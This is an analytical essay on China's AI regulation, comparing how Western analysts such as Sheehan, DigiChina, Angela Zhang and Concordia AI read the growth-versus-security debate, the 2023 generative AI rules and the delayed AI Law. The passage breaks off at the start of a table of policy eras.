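# How Western analysts read China's debate over inclusive or security-first AI regulation

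## The debate, the rules and the analysts

China regulates artificial intelligence through a series of rules, each covering one kind of service, rather than through one comprehensive statute. Its internet regulator issued the first at the end of 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT appeared. Chinese officials, lawyers and companies have argued ever since over how strictly the state should regulate an industry that it also wants to lead the world by 2030.

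One camp favours "inclusive and prudent" supervision (包容审慎监管), under which regulators treat a new industry lightly at first and step in as its risks become clear. The other favours security-first control, under which a service must meet the state's security and content requirements before the public can use it, even if this slows growth. Readers who cannot read Chinese depend on a handful of analysts who cover the debate in English, and those analysts do not all interpret it the same way.

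### Two positions and one ambiguous word

Official statements endorse both AI development and security. In the government's question-and-answer sheet on its 2023 generative AI rules, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, officials quote Xi Jinping telling the Politburo to value the development of general-purpose AI, build an ecosystem for innovation and guard against risks. *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* (Yao, 2025), by the Fudan University scholar Xu Yao, likewise defines the objective as seizing the opportunities of rapid progress while guarding against "the risks of unchecked development". The disagreement is about what a regulator should do when the two goals conflict, and it is easier to see in drafting choices than in speeches.

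The growth camp's slogan comes from Zhang Linghan, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law who also sits on the United Nations advisory body on AI. On 14 July 2023, a day after the government published the generative AI rules, the magazine *Caijing* ran her commentary under a headline that translates as "failure to develop is the greatest insecurity" (不发展是最大的不安全). By this logic, technological backwardness is itself a security failure, so a rule that stunts the industry fails by the security camp's own standard. An official who worries first about political stability can accept this argument and still answer that a chatbot could spread a forbidden claim within hours, whereas falling behind takes years.

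In *Progressive AI regulation*, Zhang Linghan (2026) calls the Chinese approach "small, fast and targeted" and praises regulators for acting on observable risks instead of hypothetical ones. She also supports regulation, and in the same article she welcomes new rules on AI companions. The draft statute she wrote with other scholars, Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, would broadly permit training models on copyrighted material but make developers, providers and users liable when someone misuses an AI tool.

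Security-first control has no comparable advocate in print. Its vocabulary comes from Xi, who demanded in a 2018 speech that AI be safe (or secure), reliable and controllable. The practical case for it appears in the regulator's own drafts. According to Sun and Zeng, in *Unveiling China’s Generative AI Regulation*, the main danger the regulator foresaw in April 2023 was that people would use the technology to spread sensitive or false information, manipulate public opinion and set off social mobilisation. If that is the danger, checking a service after launch is too late.

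Both camps use the word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". Matt Sheehan (2023) notes in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* that the "security self-assessment" companies must complete could just as correctly be translated as "safety self-assessment". Both translations refer to the same form, but to an English reader "security" suggests censors and state secrets, while "safety" suggests engineers testing a model for dangerous behaviour.

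Translation can make a policy seem to have changed when it hasn't. In *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated one clause of the April 2023 draft as a duty to provide "secure" services. In AGORA's English copy of the final rules, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the matching clause calls for "safe" services. The Chinese word is 安全 in both versions. Something similar happened with Zhang Linghan's headline. In *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang presents Zhang Linghan's argument as a claim about "the biggest threat to our national security", which is narrower than the headline because the headline doesn't include the word "national".

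### The regulator and its rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) drafted all the main AI rules. It is both a party organ and a government agency, it draws its authority from a commission that Xi chairs, and its predecessor belonged to the party's propaganda department, as Angela Zhang recounts. Its original job was to control online content. According to Sheehan, it usually writes a draft itself, often with experts from think tanks attached to other ministries, and then brings in those ministries as co-signatories.

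Its first rule, dated 31 December 2021, covers recommendation algorithms, the systems that decide what appears in a news feed or how long a courier has for a delivery. The rule grew out of the party's alarm in 2017 over ByteDance's news apps, but the final text also protects workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. It created the algorithm registry, a state filing system where providers disclose how they train and use certain algorithms, including the datasets. The public can see a shortened version of each filing. Some companies have had to make more than five filings for a single app.

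The second rule, of November 2022, covers "deep synthesis", meaning synthetically generated or altered text, images, audio and video. It requires providers to label content that could mislead people. The CAC finished it five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Officials soon judged it inadequate for chatbots and wrote a third rule, on generative AI, which covers almost the same technology but adds requirements on training data and generated text. Both later rules reuse the registry. Measures on labelling followed in 2025, and on human-like AI companions in 2026.

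A comprehensive AI Law was supposed to sit above these rules, and the State Council, China's cabinet, put one on its legislative plan in 2023. At the end of 2025, Shi Jianzhong, a senior government adviser, was still using the party's legal newspaper to call for legislation. MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025) described his call as rekindling the debate over how Beijing should regulate AI.

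### From the April draft to the July text

The generative AI rule is the best single example of how the two positions interact, because the final text differs visibly from the draft. The CAC published the draft on 11 April 2023. The government published the final version, the Interim Measures, on 13 July with a date of 10 July, and it took effect on 15 August.

| Matter | April draft | July Interim Measures |
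|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products and serving the mainland public (Art. 2) | Serving the mainland public; explicit exemption for organisations that develop or use the technology without doing so (Art. 2) |
| Generated content | Must be "true and accurate" (Art. 4(4)) | Providers take "effective measures" to raise accuracy and reliability (Art. 4(5)) |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity (Art. 7(4)) | Providers take "effective measures" to improve the same qualities (Art. 7(4)) |
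| Forbidden output | Filter it, and retrain within three months so that it does not recur (Art. 15) | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities; no deadline (Art. 14) |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Every service, before it reaches the public (Art. 6) | Services able to sway public opinion or mobilise society (Art. 17) |
| Penalties where other laws are silent | Warnings up to suspension or termination, with a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Art. 20) | Warnings up to suspension; no fine (Art. 21) |
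| Issuing bodies | CAC alone | CAC and six other agencies |

The "inclusive and prudent" formula is in Article 3 of the final text, which says the state is to apply 包容审慎和分类分级监管 to generative AI services. The translation that AGORA hosts renders this as "tolerant and cautious graded management by category", so a reader searching for the usual English phrase would miss it. Cai (2023), *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿*, a side-by-side comparison of the two Chinese versions by the lawyer Cai Peng, marks Article 3 as "newly added". The April draft had no equivalent. Its Article 3 supported innovation in basic technologies, and that material was moved to Article 6 and much expanded.

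Part of the apparent retreat from regulating research is an artefact of English translation. In the translation by Huang and colleagues, the draft covered the research, development and use of generative AI products *and* the provision of services to the public, as though a laboratory with no public product had to comply. Sun and Zeng called the widely circulated translation with this wording misleading. They read the Chinese as applying only to those who developed or used such products and also served the public with them. The grammar supports their reading, since the original is one conditional clause. The explicit exemption for companies, universities and research institutes is new, however, and it settled a real doubt about whether the rules covered services licensed for a firm's internal use.

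The draft held providers legally responsible for the accuracy of generated content, which no developer of a large language model could guarantee, because the training data comes from millions of web pages and the model sometimes invents facts. The final text holds providers responsible for their efforts to achieve accuracy. Sun and Zeng, in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, describe this as a move from outcome-based to conduct-based obligations. Article 4(1) still forbids generating false information, though its wording changed from "false information" to "fake and harmful information".

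Article 14 drops the draft's three-month deadline for retraining but keeps model optimisation training as a way to correct a system that has produced illegal content. It also adds a duty to report the matter to the authorities.

The draft's rule on security assessment treated every public generative AI service as one that could move public opinion. During the consultation, seven Chinese scholars proposed that the CAC assess only services that actually had that capacity, and Article 17 now sets that limit. Its phrase, "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", already governed the algorithm registry. Article 22 defines several terms but not this one, so the relief for any given company depends on how the CAC applies it. The newsletter writers Jia and Wang (2023) point out in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known* that the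 final article no longer says the assessment must come *before* launch.

They also noted that the clause requiring users to give their real names had been deleted, and concluded that people could now technically use the services anonymously. That conclusion seems hasty, because the deleted clause only invoked the Cybersecurity Law, which the Interim Measures still cite as part of their legal basis. A ban on profiling users from what they type was also deleted.

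Some changes made the July text stricter than the April draft, so it is incomplete to describe it as simply looser. The opening article adds the preservation of national security and the public interest to the draft's aims of healthy development and standardised application. The list of forbidden content now includes harm to national security and to the nation's image, although it drops the draft's vague category of content that might upset economic or social order. Inspectors can now require technical and data support from a provider, while the draft only required providers to supply information. Article 20 directs the CAC to have other bodies block foreign services that break the rules.

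### Who the analysts are

Sheehan works at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, and his 2023 paper was the first in a series of three. He breaks a finished regulation into its terms and requirements, then traces each one back through state media, academic writing and ministry drafts, and checks his findings in conversations with Chinese policy actors. The result is the "policy funnel", a four-layer model of how a Chinese AI rule takes shape. The paper appeared on 10 July 2023, three days before the Interim Measures became public, so its discussion of generative AI covers the April draft. Carnegie later added a note that the final regulation was "significantly less restrictive" than the draft.

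Angela Huyue Zhang is a law professor and should not be confused with Zhang Linghan, whom she quotes. She draws on statutes, court rulings, press reports and the record of how Chinese agencies treated technology companies before, during and after the 2020 to 2022 crackdown, supplemented by interviews with lawyers. She is known for the "dynamic pyramid model" of Chinese regulation. Her article on AI adds an argument about the expressive function of law, meaning what a law achieves by signalling intentions and coordinating behaviour, apart from any penalties.

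DigiChina, a project at Stanford University, mainly publishes translations of Chinese technology policy, often with a forum in which invited specialists comment on the document. Four translators and an editor, Graham Webster, produced its version of the April draft. Forum contributors speak for themselves, so no single interpretation should be attributed to the project. Its influence comes from which documents it chooses and which English words it uses, and the dispute over Article 2 illustrates how much word choice can matter.

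Concordia AI tracks Chinese work on frontier AI safety, which deals with severe risks from the most capable general-purpose models, such as loss of human control or help with weapons. It also produces translations, and its *State of AI Safety in China* reports cover technical research, company practice and policy together.

This group is only loosely "Western". Concordia AI works from Beijing. Angela Zhang wrote her article as a professor at the University of Hong Kong, where she directed a centre for Chinese law. She moved to the University of Southern California in 2024. The four analysts share an English-speaking readership.

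The analysts also draw on one another's work. Angela Zhang cites Sheehan in her first footnote and calls him a highly regarded expert. She cites a DigiChina article for her account of the CAC's powers. Her passage on how little Chinese laboratories tested their models for dangerous capabilities relies on a Concordia AI report, so both sources rest on the same observations. When scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed a model AI law in August 2023, Concordia AI organised the English translation. DigiChina published it as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0* (2023), with a note that its own editors had not checked the text for accuracy. Angela Zhang then cited that translation.

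The overlap extends to the secondary literature. Jingxian Zeng, who co-wrote the two Sun and Zeng commentaries, held a fellowship at the centre Angela Zhang directed and was the research assistant on her article, which may help explain why the two accounts of the July changes are so similar. In *Navigating China’s regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, Zou and Zhang quote Sheehan's claim that China was first to set detailed, binding rules for common AI applications.

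More than one of these accounts draws on Zhang Linghan. Sheehan lists her among the notable scholars shaping Chinese AI governance, and Angela Zhang quotes her to support the view that advocates of development had gained the upper hand. Zhang Linghan knows the process closely, but she also took part in the debate and had her own draft law to promote.

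## Evidence from policy documents and drafting history

Sheehan and DigiChina both work mainly from official texts. Sheehan traces how finished rules came about, while DigiChina uses its forums to discuss what new documents may lead to. DigiChina announced its English translation of the April 2023 generative AI draft a day after the CAC released the Chinese text.

### From a finished rule back to its origins

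Sheehan traces the parts of a rule to their origins, a method he calls "reverse engineering". For the 2021 rule, Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, searched state media for "algorithmic recommendation" (算法推荐), an unusual phrase in the rule's title. He found it in an article every couple of months between 2014 and 2016, and then much more often, increasingly in pieces about risk. Several of those pieces attacked one news app, Toutiao. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, had told *Caijing* in December 2016 that the app needed no editor-in-chief and shouldn't teach its readers values. The *People's Daily* replied that month that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief all the more.

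Sheehan uses traces like this to fill in his policy funnel. The first layer is real-world roots, which include the event that creates a need for policy and the economic and social conditions that constrain it. For the generative AI rules, the event was ChatGPT. Xi Jinping's priorities and party ideology then determine whether officials see a problem and how they define it. Scholars, think tanks, journalists and company lobbyists argue over solutions in what Sheehan calls the "world of ideas". Finally, party and state bureaucracies write the rule and fight over it. Proposals move back and forth between these layers, and Sheehan places most of the activity on AI in the world of ideas and the bureaucracies.

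In his account, a single regulation may involve more than a hundred outside experts, some of whom write parts of it. The responsible bureau inside the CAC circulates its text to the agency's other bureaus and then to other ministries before releasing a public draft. Ministries review the text again before it is final. If the generative AI rules followed this process, the April 2023 draft already reflected two rounds of bargaining, and comparing it with the July text shows only the changes made in the last stage.

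### How "deepfakes" became "deep synthesis"

The 2022 rule on synthetic media shows what the method can and can't establish about industry influence. Official concern began with deepfakes (深度伪造), especially after a face-swapped clip of a television drama went viral in February 2019. In a May 2020 report, the in-house think tank of the technology company Tencent called that term "amateur and unscientific" and proposed "deep synthesis" (深度合成) instead. The think tank listed uses in entertainment, education and healthcare, and asked governments for a "tolerant and prudent" approach. That phrase is Sheehan's translation, very probably of the same formula that the CAC wrote into the generative AI rules in 2023.

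The term "deep synthesis" had never appeared in state media before Tencent's report. The party's Central Committee still wrote "deepfakes" in a directive of December 2020, but the CAC's draft of January 2022 used "deep synthesis" throughout. The timing makes Tencent's influence likely, though no document shows how Tencent exerted it. Sheehan says how the term entered the drafting process "remains a mystery": Tencent's lobbyists may have pushed for it, or officials may have picked up a phrase already in use.

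Regulators had been worrying mostly about face swaps, but Tencent's report encouraged them to consider synthetic text, voice and image editing as well, and the final rule covered all of these. Sheehan suggests that the report may have helped make the regulation wider in scope but somewhat milder in substance, which would be a mixed result for the growth camp.

His other detailed case has better evidence, because it rests on testimony as well as a sequence of dates. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published an exposé of food-delivery algorithms that set such tight deadlines that couriers ran red lights, and some died. The article drew on years of surveys by Chinese sociologists. The 2021 rule on recommendation algorithms required companies to protect workers' pay and rest, and advisers who took part in the drafting told Sheehan that the article prompted this. His paper is inconsistent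 about when the clause was added. One passage lists it among additions to the final text, while another says the August 2021 draft already contained such protections. The couriers themselves had little say, and police often detained the leaders of delivery strikes while officials were writing rules for the couriers' benefit.

### Information control first

Sheehan ranks four motives behind the rules. The overriding one is to make the technology serve the party's agenda, above all by controlling information to protect political and social stability. The second is concern about AI's effect on people's lives and work, which he thinks foreign observers overlook. The third is China's ambition to lead the world in AI. The last, a "nice-to-have", is prestige as a leader in regulation.

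He has good reasons for putting prestige last. China began with recommendation algorithms, which barely featured in the international debate, whereas a country trying to impress foreigners would probably have started with something else. The 2021 rule also doesn't contain the words "artificial intelligence". Chinese policy advisers told him that going first was a nuisance, because they had hoped to learn from the European Union's AI Act before writing their own rules.

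The top of the ranking is less certain, because it partly reflects which documents he chose. The 2023 paper covers national documents that regulate AI and leaves out those that promote the industry. The 2024 paper covers only rules that the CAC drafted. The CAC's job is policing online content, so it will naturally write rules about online content. Someone who read industrial plans instead would probably rank AI leadership first. His documents do support the claim that, in its own rules, the CAC starts from information control and treats growth as a limit on how much those rules may cost.

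### Specialists on two drafts

In DigiChina's forum *How will China’s Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?* (2023), most contributors thought the April draft would burden industry. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who had helped translate the draft, expected its data requirements to make it hard for Chinese developers to assemble datasets large enough to compete. Kimball Chen, a student editor, thought the accuracy requirement would divert money into checking data and outputs. Paul Triolo, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, saw the draft as an attempt to make companies align their models politically, since censors could no longer rely on blocking keywords. He doubted that the CAC had the skills to supervise this.

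Two contributors gave more weight to industrial policy. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University thought the rules would push companies towards narrower products in cars, household goods and rural healthcare, where political questions rarely arose and state support was plentiful. Zac Haluza, an associate editor at DigiChina, expected developers to aim for regulatory "safe zones" such as industrial and administrative software. On this view, control and growth are compatible as long as companies grow in the sectors the state favours.

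The July revision softened the clauses on data and accuracy that had worried Toner and Chen. They had identified the draft's contentious provisions, but their predictions about its effects went untested because the draft never took effect. Creemers's forecast can be tested, and it now looks less accurate. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a powerful model that alarmed American policymakers, and Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group described Chinese models as approaching the frontier.

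Four months after the first forum, DigiChina convened another on the model AI law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS). The model law relied mainly on a "negative list" of AI activities. Developing or offering anything on the list would require a government permit, while everything else would require only a filing. The model law also proposed a National AI Office to coordinate regulation.

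In DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023), Jason Zhou of Concordia AI called the draft "flexible and pragmatic". He and another contributor, Mingli Shi, added that the outcome depended on what went on the list of AI that needs a permit. A short list would free most of the industry and a long or vague one could hold it back, but the draft gave no criteria for what to include. Johanna Costigan was more optimistic, reasoning that a list of what is off-limits makes everything else plainly allowed. Calling the listed items off-limits overstates the restriction, because they are allowed with a permit. Qiheng Chen welcomed the clearer division of duties between those who build models and those who sell services, but objected that the draft gave no relief to open-source developers, who often can't afford continuing compliance.

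Scholars have since classified the same draft quite differently. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe the CASS model as centralised and precautionary, and contrast it with the "flexible, tiered" draft that Zhang Linghan and other scholars wrote. Readers disagree partly because they compare the CASS draft with different texts. Its list of exceptions looks liberal next to the CAC's April 2023 text, which required a security assessment of every public service, but looks like a licensing system next to Zhang Linghan's draft.

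Shi compared the existing division of authority over AI to "nine dragons governing water", a Chinese metaphor for having too many authorities in charge of the same thing. Earlier scholars had wanted a single privacy regulator for the same reason, but the 2021 privacy law left several agencies responsible for privacy. Shi concluded that the proposed AI office would need explicit powers, and that lawmakers would have to take some powers away from existing bodies.

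### The AI Law that has not arrived

Sheehan's boldest forecast in 2023 was that China would follow its narrow rules with a "capstone" AI Law. He based this on internet regulation, where many ministry rules had led to the Cybersecurity Law of 2017. He wrote that a draft could appear in late 2023 or 2024, followed by six to eighteen months of revision. On that schedule, the process would have ended by about mid-2026.

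The National People's Congress, China's national legislature, listed AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft had appeared by August 2026, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. The legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, but Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, noted that the article created no new legal requirements.

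Officials have mostly promised to speed up work on AI legislation. In March 2026 the justice minister, He Rong, said the government would accelerate its study of such legislation. That summer a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner, called for a faster legislative process, according to Now Finance's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. On 3 November another commission official, Wang Ruomeng, promised to accelerate "basic, comprehensive" legislation. The business news outlet Caixin noted in its coverage of Wang's remarks that China still had no national AI statute. Three days later, with no such statute in place, the legislature's standing committee ratified the agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to People's Daily Online's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

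Scholars have filled the gap with their own drafts. A group at Nanjing University published an "AI Basic Law" on 9 April 2026, which AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) compares with the two earlier proposals. The draft is 13 pages long, while the others were about 30, and it leaves most details to later regulations. Its lead author, Chen Kun, had argued for four parallel laws: a basic law plus separate statutes on risk, innovation and the public sector. A Zhejiang University draft followed in October. Two articles in state media in April argued that conditions for a unified law were "not ripe", because a systematic statute would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. In an article that month, a legislative official suggested a middle course, which MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026)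 called "tailored".

The economic planners and Zhang Linghan, the scholar who coined the growth camp's slogan, both want an AI Law. They hope it would settle questions such as liability and copyright that now worry companies. The objection that a statute would be too rigid also comes from concern for growth. Because the growth camp is on both sides of this argument, support for the law does not imply support for security-first control, and the law's delay is weak evidence of which camp is winning.

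In August 2023, DigiChina's editor, Graham Webster, had offered a better guide to the timing. He recalled that a government office asked scholars to draft a privacy law, that they delivered one in 2005, and that the effort then stalled for years. Little of their text survived in the law that took effect in 2021. Sheehan grew more cautious between July 2023, when he thought China would "likely" release a national law in the years ahead, and February 2024, when he wrote that China was debating whether to create one at all. The funnel may also be poorly suited to this forecast, because Sheehan based it on rules that the CAC could draft and issue largely by itself. A statute has to get through the State Council and the legislature, which had taken no part in those rules.

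### Xi's personal role

In 2023 Sheehan rejected the common belief that Xi decides everything important, at least for AI. State media often describe Xi as directing policy in other areas, but they hadn't done so for the AI rules. The rules also didn't look like Xi's work, which tends to be uncompromising about trade-offs, as with the zero-Covid lockdowns. Sheehan thought Xi set the general direction and served as the final backstop.

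Xi has since become much more visible on the subject. In April 2025 he led the Politburo's first study session on AI since 2018 and called for new laws and systems to monitor risk, according to the translation in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). The official account described AI's risks as "unprecedented" and included a full paragraph on safety, a topic that usually gets only a sentence or two in such documents.

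DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* (2025) presents differing views on what would follow the speech. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thought its concrete instructions signalled "imminent regulatory action". Toner was struck by how closely the message resembled earlier ones, with no mention of large language models or agents. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI judged that the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" existing policy. Wagner and Zhou have mostly proved right. A standards body published guidelines on AI emergency response, one of the measures Xi had named, but China passed no AI Law in the following year, and the new article in the Cybersecurity Law imposed no duties.

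In July 2026 Xi attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time and gave the keynote. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* (2026), Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote that the speech contained his first known reference to "loss of control" (失控) as a risk specific to AI. She cautioned that "control" can mean several things in Chinese policy, including political control and independence from foreign technology. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China predicted tighter regulation, starting with more testing before models are released. Lu saw a real change of posture but noted that China still placed only modest requirements on the underlying models.

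Sheehan's description still holds, although the amount and specificity of the direction Xi gives have changed. None of the contributors to either forum describes Xi as shaping a particular rule. By September, AI Safety in China was reporting that China's AI regulator had flagged loss-of-control risks too. That fits Sheehan's picture of a leader who names a problem and leaves the details to the bureaucracy, although the regulator may have been moving that way already.

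### A second draft eased for industry

The rules on AI companions are a test of whether the pattern of 2023 recurred. The CAC released a draft on 27 December 2025 and, with four other agencies, issued the final version on 10 April 2026. The rules took effect on 15 July. The draft covered human-like AI in general, but the final version covers only services that provide "continuous emotional interaction" and exempts everyday tools such as tutoring bots. The draft required a human to take over the conversation if a user seemed suicidal. The final version instead requires providers to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. A chapter title also changed from "service regulation" to "service promotion and regulation".

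The final rules, however, strengthened protections for children. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or family members. They must build separate modes for different age groups, where the draft had required only a single minor mode, and obtain parental consent for users under 14. Elsewhere, the CAC dropped requirements that companies couldn't meet at scale, as AI Safety in China had expected.

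In two prominent cases now, the CAC has published a demanding draft and then relaxed it for industry while tightening the parts it cared about most. Those parts included national security in 2023 and concerned children in 2026. The 2026 case also complicates Sheehan's ranking of motives, because the strictest clauses address social harm, which he ranks second, and have little to do with controlling information.

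### Private bargaining and daily practice

Neither pair of texts shows why the CAC gave way. Companies may have persuaded officials that a clause was unworkable, or another ministry may have demanded the change as a condition of signing. The CAC may also have published a strict draft knowing that it would soften it later. Any of these explanations would fit the same texts. Sheehan acknowledges that most of the drafting happens "behind closed doors", and his interviews gave him only occasional glimpses of it.

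Practice can also differ widely from the text. The 2021 rule required a company to file its algorithm within ten business days of starting operation, and such filings in China have traditionally not needed approval. The Interim Measures of 2023 required generative AI providers to meet these existing filing duties, which was light regulation on paper. But Sheehan reports that officials withheld acceptance of a filing until they were satisfied that the model was safe, which turned the registry into something close to a licensing system. A draft standard of October 2023 proposed that objectionable material make up less than 4 percent of each training dataset and that more than 90 percent of a model's answers to sensitive prompts be acceptable. Someone who compared only the April and July texts would conclude that the CAC had loosened its control over new chatbots, and would miss that it was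 gaining the power to hold them back.

A rule can also be stricter on paper than in practice. Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, said in DigiChina's 2023 forum that China's privacy law already restricted harmful automated decisions about individuals, but that as far as he knew nobody had enforced those provisions.

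## Evidence from enforcement and policy cycles

Angela Zhang starts from how agencies use their rules. Her 2024 book, *High Wire*, explains Chinese regulators' campaign against the country's technology companies from late 2020 to early 2022, and its last chapter applies the same explanation to AI. In July 2025, Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan published a different account of the policy cycle, *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, for the Carnegie Endowment. Both accounts have implications for when Beijing will tighten control of AI, and enforcement since 2025 provides a first test of them.

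### The dynamic pyramid

Zhang compares Chinese governance to acrobats forming a human pyramid on a tightrope, the image behind the book's title. Party leaders stand at the top, followed by the agencies, the companies, and finally the consumers and small businesses that use online platforms. Zhang describes a hierarchical structure that leads to a volatile process and, in turn, a fragile outcome.

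Officials answer to their superiors rather than voters, so they watch closely for signs of what the leadership wants. While leaders favour an industry, an agency that disciplines it takes a political risk, so most agencies do little. Problems build up, and leaders hear about them late because reports get lost or distorted on their way up the hierarchy, as Angela Zhang told Hendrix (2024) in *How China Regulates Tech*. Once leaders demand action, the incentives reverse, and officials show loyalty by being tough. They also have to protect their agency's turf while every other agency is trying to expand, as Zhang explained to The Wire China. Companies seldom fight back and few checks slow the campaign, so it goes too far, investors flee, and leaders have to signal that it is over. Agencies then become timid again, and new problems build up.

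Her main case began with about ten years of lenient regulation. Leaders saw consumer internet companies as a source of growth and jobs, and antitrust officials let Alibaba and Tencent buy other companies with almost no scrutiny. By 2020 Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group, was preparing the largest share sale in history, which valued it at about $320 billion, more than JPMorgan. China's central bank had been trying to restrain such companies since 2018, because it would have to step in if one collapsed. In October 2020 Jack Ma, who controlled Ant, challenged the financial regulators in a speech. On 2 November four regulators released draft rules that would make online lenders put up at least 30 percent of any loan they funded jointly with a bank. The authorities halted Ant's share sale the next day, and about a week later the antitrust regulator published draft guidelines for online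 platforms.

On Christmas Eve the antitrust regulator announced in a single sentence that it was investigating Alibaba, and the company's shares fell by more than 13 percent the next trading day. Four months later the regulator fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, the largest fine in Chinese antitrust history, but the shares rose because investors were relieved. Banking, data security and education agencies also took harsh measures. The campaign cost technology companies more than $1 trillion in market value before the government signalled its end in early 2022.

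Zhang thinks the regulators had good reasons to act, and she rejects the idea that the party simply wanted to crush private business. But the campaign achieved few of its aims. In *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, an interview published by The Strategist, she said it seemed to have entrenched the dominant companies and driven capital away from consumer technology. It also left investors so nervous that an isolated draft rule on video games alarmed them in December 2023. She expects the memory of this to make agencies very cautious about AI.

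Reviewers found the model useful but questioned parts of it. Yan (2025), in a review of *High Wire*, objects that Zhang uses the word "regulation" loosely, for practices that have little in common with its Western meaning. Yan recalls that police could once take control of an online company by unplugging its broadband connection. Zhang also collected more than 1,000 court judgments involving large platforms, and Yan regrets that the findings occupy so little of the book. The judgments could have shown how far the pattern extends beyond a few famous cases. Yeo, also reviewing the book, asks which conditions would turn regulators against generative AI. The model implies that a crackdown follows a lax period, but not how long the lax period lasts. Yeo also doubts that the CAC is as short of capacity as Zhang suggests, given its political power.

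### The Interim Measures as a signal

Angela Zhang's article on AI borrows the idea of law's expressive function, its role as a signal, from the legal scholar Richard McAdams. She thinks this function is unusually strong in China. Officials and judges follow policy where a law is vague, so they look for signals even in what it omits. A finished rule is more credible than a speech because several agencies had to agree on it. New rules also help bring the bureaucracy into line during campaigns, as the two drafts of November 2020 did.

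On this view, the 2023 Interim Measures matter mostly because of what the CAC removed from the draft between April and July. Much of what remains repeats older law. For instance, providers must not infringe intellectual property when they train a model, but the Measures don't define infringement. Zhang concludes that the Measures protect the public very little, and that their main effect was to show investors and officials that the growth camp had won. She calls the approach "bifurcated" because the state controls information strictly but treats industry favorably.

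Investors don't seem to have found the signal very persuasive. Singer and Sheehan report that venture investment in Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost 50 percent in the year to early 2025, though slow growth and tension with the United States also put investors off.

Her evidence from enforcement is stronger. The CAC approved services from 11 companies within about two weeks of the Measures taking effect, and more than 40 models and applications by January 2024. Lawyers she interviewed in December 2023 said many companies now only had to register their security assessments with a local CAC office. She also knew of no investigation of an AI company for violating data or intellectual property rules.

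Courts leaned the same way. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled that a user could hold copyright in an image made with Stable Diffusion, and the presiding judge said this would encourage people to use AI. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered an AI service to pay 10,000 yuan for generating pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman. The court used the Interim Measures to decide what precautions the service should have taken. The Measures therefore gave the copyright holder some protection, but the damages were negligible for a large company.

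*Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes the same rules as the most burdensome in the world. Sheehan writes that some companies waited months for approval and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial applications, roughly as Rogier Creemers had predicted in DigiChina's 2023 forum. Much of the disagreement arises because Sheehan and Zhang measure different things. Sheehan counts what a company must do before launch, including answering thousands of test questions on sensitive topics, while Zhang looks mainly at what happens afterwards to a company that misuses data or copies someone's work. Her claim that licensing had not significantly impeded *major* companies can be true even if smaller ones dropped out. Sheehan adds that years of meetings with companies have taught regulators a good deal about the technology and made enforcement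 "far more streamlined and reasonable". If so, Yeo's doubts about the CAC's supposed weakness look better founded now than when the book came out.

Zhang expects leniency for several reasons. The Chinese state makes policy for AI companies, but it also invests in them, supplies them with data and buys their products, so strict rules would hurt its own interests. American controls on chip exports make it more eager to help them. The economy had been weak since early 2023. Harms such as job losses, discrimination and breaches of privacy would get the leadership's attention if they threatened political stability, but they had not yet done so.

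That last reason is also the source of her warning. Severe AI risks remain speculative until something goes wrong, and officials are slow to pass bad news up the hierarchy, so leaders may recognise a danger only when it is too late to reverse. The Interim Measures exempt research and internal business use, and the assessments they require focus on content. Waiting until a harm is visible, the approach that Zhang Linghan praises, is a sensible policy for small, easily corrected harms such as misleading videos, but a poor one for irreversible accidents.

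Angela Zhang has also made predictions that can be checked against events. She told Hendrix in 2024 that AI regulation would stay very lax "for quite some time until something really bad happened". She told The Wire China that individuals who make deepfakes might face prosecution, but that "big tech firms like Baidu, ByteDance, MiniMax will be protected".

### Four eras and two drivers

Singer and Sheehan attribute the cycle to how leaders judge China's position. When leaders believe China is behind in technology, they loosen control to promote growth, and when they feel strong, they reassert it. A healthy economy also makes it easier for them to tighten control. Singer and Sheehan argue that these two drivers, technological confidence and economic growth, explain four eras since 2017.

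| Era | Technological confidence | Economic figures | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Go (2017 to early 2020) | Low; China is catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, minimal regulation |
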